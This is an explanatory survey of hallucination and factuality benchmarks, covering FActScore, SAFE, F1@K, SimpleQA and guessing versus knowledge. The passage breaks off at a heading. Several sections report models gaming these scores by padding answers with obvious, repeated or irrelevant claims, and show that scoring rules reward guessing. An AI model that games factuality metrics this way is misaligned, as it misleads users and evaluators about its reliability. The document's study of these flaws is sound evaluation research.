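# Measuring hallucination with fact-checked benchmarks: memorised knowledge, guessing and what the scores leave out

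## What a hallucination benchmark counts

A hallucination benchmark tests how often a language model presents falsehoods as fact. A language model is a program that learns to predict text from a very large amount of writing, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on one. The benchmark consists of questions or writing tasks, a set of facts to check the output against, and a rule for turning the results into a score. A model can score well because it stored many facts in training, or because it stored few but usually responds "I don't know" when it lacks the answer. Many published scores don't separate these two causes, which matters to anyone deciding how far to trust a model on a question that nobody has tested.

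### Errors about the world and departures from a document

A hallucination is a plausible but false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. For example, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named a closed-end investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". Either "Production Guild of Great Britain" or "I don't know" would have been a good answer.

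According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), machine translation researchers first used "hallucination" for output that had nothing to do with the source sentence. Summarisation researchers then applied it to any passage that the source document does not support, even a true one. Once models began answering questions without a document, the word came to cover false claims about the world too. These senses can conflict. Suppose a model is given a passage that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call this reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher on general question answering might not, because it is true.

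Liu and colleagues want every benchmark to specify its reference: the body of facts that counts as true, the part of it the model can see, and the rule for settling conflicts between sources. For most benchmarks, the reference is either the world or a document the user supplies. A model that names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature is wrong about the world, since Jon Fosse won it. If an article reports that a company's revenue missed expectations and the summary says it exceeded them, the summary departs from its document, and a reader can see this without checking the company's accounts. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) calls errors about the world factuality hallucinations and departures from the input faithfulness hallucinations. A summary can also depart from its document without contradicting it. Gumaan (2025), in *Theoretical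 Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models*, imagines an article about Paris whose summary adds that the city has Europe's largest rainforest.

A model can be good at one of these tasks and poor at the other. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a suite of tests from Google, measured both. On questions that models had to answer from memory, OpenAI's o3 got 57.1% right and its GPT-5 mini got 16.0%. GPT-5 mini did better on long answers that had to be based on a supplied document, where 58.3% of its answers passed, compared with 36.2% of o3's.

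Factuality is the agreement of a model's statements with facts about the world, whatever the reason for the agreement. It overlaps with hallucination but is not its exact opposite. A model whose training data ended in September 2023 will name Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. By December 2024 that answer was false, but the model had not invented it, and *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), which argues for keeping the two ideas apart, does not count it as a hallucination. The remedies also differ. Saying "I don't know" prevents a hallucination but adds nothing to what the model can correctly state, while giving the model a search engine can add a great deal.

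### Recalling a fact and having seen the test

Many tests that check answers against facts about the world forbid search because their designers want to measure parametric knowledge, meaning the facts a model can state from its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) without search or supplied documents. This knowledge depends on memorisation, which means storing particular facts from training so that the model can recall them rather than work them out.

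Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FictionalQA*, distinguish this factual memorisation from verbatim memorisation, in which a model reproduces a passage word for word. They test verbatim memorisation by giving the model the start of a training passage and checking whether it can produce the rest exactly. They test factual memorisation by asking about something the model has seen only in running text. Users nearly always want factual memorisation. Someone who asks why cats see well in the dark needs the fact, which may have come from a single encyclopedia article, but doesn't need the article's wording.

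People also use "memorisation" to mean that a benchmark's questions and answers were in the model's training data, but "leakage" or "contamination" is clearer. *Test of Time* (2025) lists exact copies, near-duplicates and derived texts among the forms of leakage, and adds that outsiders can rarely check for them because most leading developers do not publish their training data.

Remembering the answers spoils the result of a reasoning test. The effect is less clear on a test of recall, because memory is what the test measures. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. One question is who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). A model that learned this from a list of prizewinners may well know the winners for other years too, while a model that learned it from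 a leaked copy of the benchmark may know only that one answer. Both get the point, so the score overstates how well the second model would do on new questions of the same kind.

One way to look for leakage is to reword the questions. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) did this for six models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Accuracy fell for most of them as the wording moved away from the original. In law and ethics, it fell by an average of 20 percentage points when the question referred to its subject indirectly. This suggests leakage, though indirect questions may simply be harder. Deleting the exact questions from the training data would not remove the problem either. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) notes that paraphrases, fragments of solutions and old discussions can remain and still hint at the answer.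 When the remaining material is so loosely related to the test, it is hard to tell whether a model has seen the question or has just learned the subject.

### Grades and ratios

A grader, which can be a person but is usually another language model, decides whether each answer is right by comparing it with a reference. SimpleQA has three grades: correct, incorrect and not attempted. A wrong answer counts as incorrect even if the model hedges. Suppose the question is which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. A model that names Wout Weghorst, then adds that it thinks Virgil van Dijk scored too but is not sure, is graded incorrect.

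*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) adds a grade for partly correct answers. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8, so 25 is partly correct and 28.0 is wrong. If the model replies that it is not certain without checking a reliable source, that counts as an abstention, or declining to answer.

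Abstaining for lack of knowledge differs from refusing on policy grounds, as when a chatbot treats a question as forbidden. *Know2Guess* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) records the two separately. In its results, a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, returned a policy refusal on 67% of a set of questions about trivia, science, medicine and common sense. Grading all non-answers as one category would have made the model appear to admit ignorance very often.

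Long answers contain many claims, so benchmarks for long text often grade each claim separately. They report factual precision, the share of claims that a fact-check finds supported. For short answers, the most common ratio is accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, which counts abstentions as failures. Precision among attempted answers excludes abstentions. The net score is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, with abstentions worth zero.

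"Hallucination rate" has at least three meanings. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses it to mean the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly. Bang and colleagues divide the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model attempted. Jackson and colleagues divide it by the number of responses that are not correct, including abstentions and partly correct answers.

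### Knowledge and guessing as two numbers

A simple model shows how these ratios relate. Suppose that a system knows a share *k* of the answers and always gives them. On the remaining 1 − *k* it guesses at rate *g* and otherwise abstains. Leave out partly correct answers and assume that no guess is ever lucky. Then:

- accuracy = *k*
- share wrong = (1 − *k*)*g*
- share abstained = (1 − *k*)(1 − *g*)
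- precision among attempted answers = *k* / (*k* + (1 − *k*)*g*)

The hallucination rate in AA-Omniscience is (1 − *k*)*g* / (1 − *k*), which equals *g*. Precision depends on both *k* and *g*. The ratio of right to wrong answers among attempted answers is *k* / ((1 − *k*)*g*), so a system can raise its precision by knowing more or by guessing less.

Suppose system A knows 80% of the answers and guesses on 90% of the rest, while system B knows 30% and guesses on 10% of the rest.

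| | System A (*k* = 0.8, *g* = 0.9) | System B (*k* = 0.3, *g* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, per 100 questions | 80 | 30 |
| Wrong, per 100 questions | 18 | 7 |
| Abstained, per 100 questions | 2 | 63 |
| Precision among attempted answers | 82% | 81% |
| Wrong as a share of all questions | 18% | 7% |
| Wrong as a share of attempted answers | 18% | 19% |
| Wrong as a share of responses not correct | 90% | 10% |
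| Net score | 62 | 23 |

A and B have almost the same precision, but when A lacks the correct answer it nearly always gives a wrong one instead of abstaining, which B seldom does. B's "hallucination rate" can be slightly higher than A's, much lower, or one-ninth of A's, depending on which definition a publisher chooses.

The difference in guessing matters more when the questions get harder. Suppose a user moves to an obscure subject where both systems know only 5% of the answers, and their guess rates stay the same. Out of 100 questions, each system would get 5 right, but A would give about 86 wrong answers and B about 10. The earlier precision figures did not show this gap. The share of wrong answers among all questions is also an unreliable measure of guessing. If A learned more facts and its *k* rose from 0.8 to 0.9, its wrong answers would halve, from 18 to 9 per 100 questions, but it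 would still guess just as often when it didn't know the answer.

Some real models form similar pairs. On the closed-book questions in the FACTS suite, GPT-5.1 was right in 48.7% of the answers it attempted and GPT-5 mini in 49.6%. GPT-5.1 had far more knowledge, with an accuracy of 43.2% against 16.0%. But GPT-5 mini abstained on 67.6% of the questions, which gives a guess rate of roughly 20%, while GPT-5.1 abstained on 11.3%, which gives roughly 80%. *KGHaluBench* (2026) includes a pair with equal knowledge. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave responses that matched the description of the subject in 38.8% of cases, but 30% of Llama's responses were hallucinations compared with 58.7% of Gemma's, almost entirely because Llama abstained more often.

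### Where the simple model is too simple

Lucky guesses can raise a system's accuracy without any new knowledge. If the questions had four options, a quarter of blind guesses would be right, and system A's accuracy would rise from 80% to 84.5%. The effect is small when the answer must be a name, a date or a number, and Cheng and colleagues excluded yes/no questions to limit lucky guesses.

A model may also withhold an answer that it knows. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) uses a hypothetical oracle, which can tell whether the model knows the answer to each question, to sort questions into four groups by whether the model knows the answer and whether it gives one. The *k*-and-*g* model assumes that the group of known but unanswered questions is empty. No such oracle exists, so benchmarks use substitutes. Meng and colleagues call an abstention unnecessary whenever the question has an answer. By that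 measure, Qwen3-8B abstained unnecessarily on 36% of the answerable questions, but it answered only 34% of the answerable questions correctly, so many of those abstentions may have been sensible.

The guess rate varies with the questions. *Know2Guess* mixes answerable questions with ones that have no supported answer, many of them about invented names and events. Qwen3.5-9B, the best performer overall, abstained on 92% of the unanswerable questions, a guess rate of about 8%. Of the answerable questions it failed to get right, it gave a wrong answer to about 89% and abstained on the rest, though strict matching of answers to the reference may inflate the 89% somewhat. The wording of the questions may explain part of the difference. Given one question of each kind, a simple classifier that looked only at words and letter patterns could pick out the unanswerable one about 98% of the time. A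 low guess rate on made-up questions is therefore weak evidence that a model rarely guesses on real ones. The guess rate also depends on the instructions. Some tests use what Kalai and colleagues call an open rubric, which tells the model in the question how correct answers, errors and abstentions will be scored.

*k* is not a fixed quantity either. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) separates facts that a model has stored from facts that it can recall. A model may be able to say where the band Oasis played its first gig, yet fail when asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The paper counts a fact as stored if the model can usually supply it when given the Wikipedia text that leads up to it, and as known only if the model usually answers correctly under two wordings in each direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the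 2,150 facts in the test, but could not recall 25–33% of them without "thinking" (writing out intermediate steps before the answer). With thinking, models recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had stored but could not recall directly. So a benchmark can measure a different *k* for the same model if it changes the wording of the questions or the model's settings.

### Calibration and honesty

Interpreting a benchmark's score therefore requires knowing whether it reflects *k*, *g* or both, and what neither of them measures. Neither measures whether a cited source supports the claim, or whether the model gives the same answer when asked again.

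Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* uses the example of weather forecasting, where it should rain on 30% of the days forecast to have a 30% chance of rain. A model whose answers are right only half the time when its stated confidence is 75% is badly calibrated, however many facts it has learned.

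*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) treats honesty as separate from accuracy, because honesty means saying what one believes to be true, whether or not the belief is correct. A neighbour who says in good faith that the bank shuts at five, when it shuts at four, is honest but mistaken. A seller who believes a car's brakes are worn but tells the buyer they are sound is lying, even if a mechanic later finds nothing wrong with them.

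## FActScore and SAFE: checking long answers claim by claim

A short answer is usually right or wrong as a whole, but a biography or an explanation can mix true and false statements, often within one sentence. *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found such a mixture in 40% of the sentences in biographies that ChatGPT wrote. Its method, FActScore, therefore grades each claim separately and reports factual precision. Most later tests of long answers follow the same plan.

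### How FActScore works

FActScore has four steps:

1. The model under test writes a text for each prompt in a set. In the original study the prompt was "Tell me a bio of", followed by a person's name.
2. A person or a language model splits each text into atomic facts, which are short sentences that each contain one piece of information.
3. A grader looks up each atomic fact in a chosen knowledge source, such as Wikipedia, and decides whether the source supports it.
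4. The share of supported facts is the score for that text. The average of these shares is the model's FActScore.

The average leaves out any prompt that the model declined to answer. For a response *y* with a list of atomic facts *A*, and a knowledge source *C*, the formula is:

- *f*(*y*) = (number of facts in *A* that *C* supports) / (number of facts in *A*)
- FActScore = average of *f*(*y*) over the prompts to which the model responds

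Suppose a model writes this about an invented botanist: "Ilse Marant was a Belgian botanist, born in Ghent in 1912. She taught in Leuven, discovered two species of orchid and died in Lisbon in 1987." The text contains eight atomic facts: her nationality, her profession, the place and year of her birth, her teaching, her discovery, and the place and year of her death. Her Wikipedia article gives 1921 as the year of birth and doesn't mention where she died, but it supports the other six facts. The biography scores 6/8, or 75%. The wrong year and the unmentioned city lower the score by the same amount, although Lisbon may well be correct.

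Suppose that Wikipedia supports 4 of the 10 facts in the model's next biography, and that the model says it has no information about a third person. FActScore leaves out the refusal, so the model's score is the average of 75% and 40%, or 57.5%. If the refusal counted as a zero, the average would be 38.3%. Like precision among attempted answers on short questions, FActScore therefore rises when a model declines to write about people it knows little about.

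For this formula, Min and colleagues assume that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. They chose biographies and Wikipedia because these meet the assumptions reasonably well, and they warned against using the method on debatable or nuanced material.

### The 2023 results

The study had three systems of the time write biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages, covering many nationalities and levels of fame. InstructGPT and ChatGPT wrote from memory, while PerplexityAI used a search engine. InstructGPT then split the biographies into atomic facts, and human annotators corrected the lists. Other annotators labelled each fact as supported, not supported or irrelevant, at a cost of about $4 per biography.

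| | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of prompts answered | 99.5% | 85.8% | 90.7% |
| Atomic facts per biography | 26.3 | 34.7 | 40.8 |
| FActScore | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| Score if refusals count as zero | 42.3% | 50.0% | 64.9% |

FActScore leaves out the people a model refused to write about. By this measure, ChatGPT leads InstructGPT by about 16 points, but the lead falls to about 8 points if refusals count as zero.

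ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. Facts near the end of a biography were also less reliable than those near the beginning. PerplexityAI could have scored 100% by copying the right Wikipedia page, so Min and colleagues examined 30 of its unsupported facts. In a third of the cases, a single Wikipedia sentence contradicted a word or number in the text. In others, the system had copied an opinion, such as a journalist's praise of the actor Chadwick Boseman, and presented it as fact. Three of the 30 were annotators' mistakes.

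To avoid the cost of human checking, the researchers also built an automatic version. It retrieves Wikipedia passages for each atomic fact and asks a language model whether the fact is true or false. They reported that a system's average score from the automatic version was within 2 percentage points of its score from human checkers, though mistakes on single facts can cancel out in an average. The best grader also depended on the system being tested. One grader built on the open model LLaMA was off by 0.4 points for ChatGPT but by 9.9 points for PerplexityAI.

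The automatic version then graded 500 new biographies from each of 12 models. GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar precision, but GPT-4 declined fewer prompts and wrote 61 facts per biography, compared with ChatGPT's 37. The extra information did not raise GPT-4's FActScore.

### SAFE and LongFact

Biographies are a narrow test, and a person's Wikipedia page may omit facts that appear elsewhere. In 2024, Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced LongFact, a set of 2,280 questions that GPT-4 wrote on 38 topics, and SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which checks the answers with Google Search. The questions ask for long answers about concepts or objects, in fields from music to chemistry.

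According to *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024), SAFE splits an answer into claims using almost the same instructions as FActScore. It then rewrites each claim to stand alone, for example by naming the film in "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford". Next, it discards claims that it judges irrelevant to the question, searches the web for evidence on the rest, and has a language model decide whether the results support each one.

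*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared both methods with human annotators. Three annotators with full internet access judged 786 atomic facts from biographies, and the majority verdict counted as correct. FActScore agreed with the majority on 70.0% of the facts and SAFE on 84.5%. FActScore disagreed mainly because it checked only a single Wikipedia page. In a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, it rejected the claim that Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*, because that fact is on the film's page but not on Flaherty's.

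SAFE took 29 minutes and cost 49 cents per answer. Zhao and colleagues reached 89.3% agreement for 7 cents with BAFE, which checks Wikipedia first and runs one web search only for claims that Wikipedia doesn't support. Training a small model to do the whole job also saves time. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes one, VeriFastScore, which extracts and checks all the claims in roughly a single pass. Cost is therefore much less of an obstacle than it was in 2024.

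### F1@K and the choice of K

A model could get perfect precision by writing one safe sentence. The SAFE team therefore added a target number of facts, *K*. If an answer contains *T* claims, of which *S* are supported, then:

- precision *P* = *S* / *T*
- recall *R* = *S* / *K*, or 1 if *S* is greater than *K*
- F1@K = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), or 0 if *S* is 0

The last line is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low when either is low. "Recall" here measures only whether the answer contains enough supported claims, whatever they are about.

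The choice of *K* can reverse a ranking. Compare a short answer with 18 supported claims out of 20 and a long one with 60 out of 80:

| *K* | Short answer (precision 90%) | Long answer (precision 75%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 22 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 60 | 0.45 | 0.86 |

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines *K* as the number of supported facts a user desires, but researchers often set it to the median number of claims in the answers of the models they are testing. Song and colleagues used 26 for biographies and 11 for ordinary chatbot requests. With *K* set this way, a concise model loses points when the other models in the comparison are wordy, even if its own answers stay the same. Of two versions of GPT-3.5, the one that averaged about 16 sentences per answer scored 56.0, while the one that averaged about 9 scored 43.5, which Song and colleagues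 attribute to its shorter answers.

F1@K can also reward guessing. While *S* is below *K*, the formula simplifies to 2*S* / (*T* + *K*), so adding a claim raises the expected score if its chance of being rated supported is more than half the current score. With *K* at 60, the short answer above scores 0.45, so any claim with more than a 22.5% chance helps. If the model adds 40 guesses and 12 are supported, precision falls from 90% to 50%, but F1@K rises from 0.45 to 0.50. Once an answer has *K* supported claims, another claim helps only if its chance of being rated supported is higher than the answer's current precision.

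### Larger models usually score higher

Min and colleagues found that precision rose with model size in two families, Alpaca and Vicuna. All three sizes of Alpaca answered every prompt with about 17 facts, so the largest didn't achieve higher precision by declining prompts or writing less. The Vicuna result is harder to interpret because the larger model declined 23% of the prompts and the smaller one 9%.

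Later tests on other kinds of questions mostly gave similar results. Song and colleagues found that scores rose with model size across 16 models, though Qwen1.5-1.8B outscored two models about four times as large. *VeriFact* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested three sizes of Llama 3.1. As size increased, precision rose from 63% to 72% to 77%, and recall against a list of expected facts rose from 37% to 40% to 46%. Larger models can store more facts, which would explain both gains, but none of these tests separates that effect from improvement in choosing which facts to leave out.

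### Saying less, and saying what matters

FActScore measures only precision, so a model can improve its score by writing less. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of the same 183 people at different lengths. Requesting shorter biographies raised precision from 90.5% at about 500 words to 94.5% at about 100.

To find out why precision dropped, Zhao and colleagues planted an error in the first sentence of a biography. The sentences after the second were no less accurate than before, so early mistakes weren't spreading through the text. Precision dropped more when the model kept writing about one subject than when it covered several. They concluded that the model uses its most reliable facts first and then less reliable ones.

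A precise answer can also fail to address the question. In Liu and colleagues' tests of VeriFact, one question was why English was not the official language of the United States. Llama-3.1-70B responded that the country had no official language at the federal level, but gave no reason. The answer got 100% for precision and 34% for recall. Their benchmark, FactRBench, measures recall by comparing each answer with a list of facts that a good answer should contain. For 447 of its 1,096 questions, the list comes from popular human answers on Reddit, and for the rest it comes from the verified claims of four language models.

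This is a better measure of recall than counting up to *K*, but the score depends heavily on who wrote the list. GPT-4o covered 77% of the expected facts when the list came from language models, including GPT-4o itself, and 17% when it came from Reddit users. The questions also differed, so the source of the list may not explain the whole gap. Neither figure is a reliable estimate of the share of relevant facts that GPT-4o includes in general.

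A related problem is that every claim counts equally. If the model had called Ilse Marant a footballer instead of a botanist, the error would have lowered the score by one-eighth, the same as the wrong year of birth. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (*Beyond Precision*, 2026) collect expected facts from retrieved documents and have a language model rate each from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for importance to the topic. They then give highly rated facts more weight when calculating recall. They found that models cover the most important facts better than the full set. But the weights apply only to facts that an answer should include, so a serious false claim still lowers precision no more than a trivial one.

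Some questions have no fixed list of expected facts. If someone asks for traditional dishes that use a certain ingredient, two answers can name entirely different dishes and be equally good. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) proposes scoring guides for such cases. A guide can require enough valid examples without naming any particular one, or the stages of a process in the right order. Work since 2025 has produced real measures of completeness, but each relies on someone's judgement of what a complete answer contains.

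### Padding with obvious claims

A model can also raise its precision by adding statements that are almost certain to be true. In *Core*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out that a biography of Joe Biden could get a perfect score by repeating that Biden is a human. They trained two models to write biographies full of obvious or repeated facts, then compared the results with a normal model's. The table also gives scores after applying their filter, Core.

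| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core | SAFE | SAFE with Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, normal | 54.0% | 49.6% | 61.7% | 61.3% |
| Mistral-7B, obvious facts | 83.0% | 36.2% | 84.8% | 29.6% |
| Mistral-7B, repeated facts | 78.0% | 21.9% | 80.6% | 14.5% |
| GPT-2, obvious facts | 82.2% | 0.7% | 70.3% | 0.4% |

GPT-2, a small model from 2019, contains little information about most of these people, but its empty biographies scored higher than Mistral's normal ones under both methods.

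Core filters the claims after an answer is split up and before they are checked. If one claim follows from another, it keeps only one of them. It also weights each claim by how surprising it is, given stock statements such as "this person exists" or "this person is famous", and selects the set of claims with the greatest total weight. In these tests, the filter removes the advantage of padding. However, it depends on other language models to judge which claims follow from which, and Jiang and colleagues don't promise that it will stop every trick.

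This fix has not become standard. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, studied models trained to score well on factuality. One training method, FactGRPO, rewarded any claim supported by evidence, even if it was irrelevant to the prompt, and 36% of the resulting biographies contained irrelevant claims. When Amatya and colleagues removed irrelevant claims before scoring, precision fell by 4 to 15 percentage points for every method that produced long answers.

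SAFE had a relevance check, but Song and colleagues left it out of their own method because they found that it also discarded claims worth checking. Zhao and colleagues dropped it too, saying that they saw no completely irrelevant statements in the answers they examined. Omitting the check may be reasonable for ordinary answers, but it is a poor choice when a developer uses the score as a training target, because training can then teach a model to produce the irrelevant claims that the check would have caught.

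### True claims in a misleading order

Checking claims one at a time ignores the relations between them. Suppose a man is violent towards his partner, and she then leaves him and goes out with someone else. A text that puts her going out with someone else first suggests that this provoked the violence, even though each event happened.

In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) built MontageLie, a benchmark of such texts. They started with 1,303 accurate summaries of books and television episodes, split each into events, shuffled them, and had a language model write a smooth story in the shuffled order. A good metric should score the accurate summary higher than the misleading one. Zheng and colleagues measured this with AUC-ROC, a statistic that is 50% for a metric that does no better than chance and 100% for one that always scores the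 accurate summary higher.

FActScore got 50.5%, while GPT-4o mini, a language model that read the whole text at once, got 64.2%. Zheng and colleagues then designed DoveScore, which checks individual claims and compares the order of events with the source. It got 65.3%, but only 57.9% on texts with the fewest changes in order, so this weakness remains largely unsolved. The test measures agreement with a supplied document and doesn't show how often chatbots mislead in this way when nobody is trying to make them.

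### Claims that can't be checked, and claims split badly

FActScore and SAFE try to check everything in a long answer, including advice, comparisons and opinions. Song and colleagues found that SAFE extracted "I am 1000% better" and "3.2 is a number" as claims. Their metric, VeriScore, extracts only claims about events or states that evidence could plausibly confirm or refute. It also gives the splitter the surrounding sentences, so that each claim makes sense alone. Annotators preferred VeriScore's lists of claims to SAFE's in 93% of comparisons. In fiction, where there is little to verify, VeriScore extracted only 0.03 claims per sentence.

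This mostly solves the problem of opinions, but many factual claims are still hard to check. Annotators compared 320 of VeriScore's claims with search results. The results supported 55%, contradicted 3%, and were inconclusive for the other 42%, often because no result mentioned the connection between the parts of a claim. VeriScore counts inconclusive claims as unsupported, so a low score can mean that a model made things up or that its claims were too complex to check against a few lines of search results.

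A splitter can also change the meaning of a claim. SAFE, for example, dropped the condition from a claim that the price of gold could fall by 20–50% if demand for jewellery disappeared. For the VeriFact study, Liu and colleagues had annotators check 451 claims that SAFE had extracted. About 13% lacked something the reader needed, most often a condition. When people completed such claims in a larger sample, the verdict changed for 25% of them. Fewer claims were supported and more were contradicted, so bad splitting had made the models look better than they were.

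VeriFact uses several language models to find and repair incomplete claims. On answers chosen because they were hard to split, 23% of its claims were incomplete, compared with 57% of SAFE's. Splitting is now reliable for plain descriptive text, but less so for explanations with conditions and causes. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) manually checked 410 claims from biographies and from texts on science and geography. Only one misrepresented the original, 13 needed more context, and the splitter had missed three claims. *TriQua* (2026) tested RefChecker, which reduces every claim to a subject, a relation and an object, and found that it did well on biographies but much worse on LongFact, where claims are more complex.

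### The grader and the evidence

A FActScore result can depend as much on the grader as on the model being tested. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) rebuilt FActScore with freely available models and regraded the original biographies. GPT-4's biographies scored 73.1% and 59.9% with the two original graders, but 50.1% with the new system. The ranking of ten models was nearly the same each time, with a correlation above 0.99, although ChatGPT scored slightly higher than GPT-4 with one of the original graders. A single grader's scores can therefore separate strong models from weak ones, but a figure such as "73% factual" is hard to interpret without knowing which grader produced it.

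Checking claims one by one seems to work better than asking a language model for an overall verdict. In *Can We Trust the Judges?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) added errors to correct answers in four stages. An answer about American independence first got the wrong day, then the wrong year, and by the last stage it said the colonies had left Spanish rule. Methods that split the answer into claims tracked the increasing errors better than language models that judged the answer directly. In these tests the grader had a correct answer to compare with, which web-based checking lacks. Reviewing earlier work, Gharsallah and colleagues concluded that no metric had yet proved robust and efficient across tasks.

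The evidence used to check claims matters at least as much. Jafari and colleagues graded biographies of the 183 people from the FActScore study against a limited set of retrieved documents. GPT-4o mini scored 13% for precision, and none of the six models tested scored above 14.1%. Zhao and colleagues, who used Wikipedia and then the web, gave GPT-4o more than 90% on biographies of the same people. GPT-4o is the stronger model, but that can hardly explain such a large gap. Jafari and colleagues found that the documents neither supported nor contradicted most of the failed claims.

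Amatya and colleagues took five training methods whose developers had reported gains in factuality, and applied each one to Llama-3.1-8B. On a common set of tests, none clearly improved on the original model, except in two cases on the long-form tests. Changing the evidence source, the value of *K* or the grader affected the results more than any of the training methods did. A gain of a few points is therefore hard to interpret unless the same grader has checked both models against the same evidence, with the same *K*.

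## SimpleQA and HalluLens: fixed questions and regenerated ones

Short questions with a single right answer avoid most of the difficulties of checking long text. The grader compares the response with a known answer instead of splitting the response into claims and searching for evidence. OpenAI released SimpleQA, a set of such questions, in October 2024, and it soon became a standard test of what models can recall without search. Its scope is narrow, and Wei and colleagues, who designed it, leave open whether models that answer short questions well also write accurate long answers.

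### How OpenAI built SimpleQA

"AI trainers" hired by OpenAI wrote the 4,326 questions while browsing the web. Each question needed one indisputable answer that would stay the same over time. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" could be answered correctly with "Chicago" or the name of a law firm, so the question had to ask for a city or a company. A question about a character's partner in a television series had to name the season.

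The questions also had to be hard. After writing one, the trainer read answers from four OpenAI models and could keep the question only if at least one answer was wrong. For most of the project, all four models were versions of GPT-4. OpenAI later swapped one for the weaker GPT-3.5, so that the test would also be useful for evaluating smaller models. Because of this selection, a score of 40% doesn't mean that a model gets 60% of everyday questions wrong. The questions were also hard for Anthropic's models, the best of which got 28.9% right in the original tests.

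A second trainer then answered each question without seeing the first trainer's answer. OpenAI kept the question only if the two answers matched and the trainers' sources came from at least two websites. About a third of the answers are dates and a quarter are people's names. Wikipedia was a source for roughly 3,500 of the questions, so most of the questions concern facts that very likely appeared in models' training data.

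### What the designers wanted from a model

Wei and colleagues describe an ideal model as one that answers as many questions correctly as it can and doesn't attempt those it isn't confident about. This is why SimpleQA has a separate grade for "not attempted". The table shows some of the 2024 results. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the guess rate, which is wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct.

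| Model | Correct | Not attempted | Wrong | F-score | Guess rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 8.6% | 0.9% | 90.5% | 8.6 | 99% |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 1.0% | 60.8% | 38.4 | 98% |
| o1-mini | 8.1% | 28.5% | 63.4% | 9.4 | 69% |
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 9.2% | 48.1% | 44.8 | 84% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 75.3% | 19.6% | 8.2 | 21% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 23.5% | 39.6% | 36.9% | 29.3 | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 35.0% | 36.1% | 35.0 | 51% |

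Larger models answered more questions correctly than smaller ones from the same company but did not always guess less often. The o1 models, which reason at length before answering, abstained more often than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) suggests that they may use the extra reasoning to identify questions they lack the knowledge to answer.

The F-score combines accuracy with precision among attempted answers by taking their harmonic mean. If *c* is the share of all questions answered correctly and *a* is the share attempted, it simplifies to:

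- F-score = 2*c* / (1 + *a*)

As with F1@K, a guess raises the expected score if its chance of being right is more than half the current score. GPT-4o, with an F-score of 38, would gain from any guess with more than a 19% chance of being right. Wei and colleagues knew about this kind of loophole and suggested a rule that avoids it: a correct answer earns one point, an abstention earns none, and a wrong answer loses *p* points. With *p* = 1, this is the net score. With *p* = 9, a model scores above zero only if more than 90% of its attempted answers are right, which no model in the 2024 tests achieved.

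The SimpleQA researchers also measured calibration, or how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. When asked to state their confidence, all four OpenAI models tested gave figures higher than their accuracy, though the larger models were closer. The researchers then asked the models each question 100 times. The more often a model repeated an answer, the more likely that answer was to be right, and for o1-preview an answer's frequency roughly matched its accuracy. So the models had some information about what they didn't know, even when their stated confidence didn't reflect it well.

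### How accuracy became the headline

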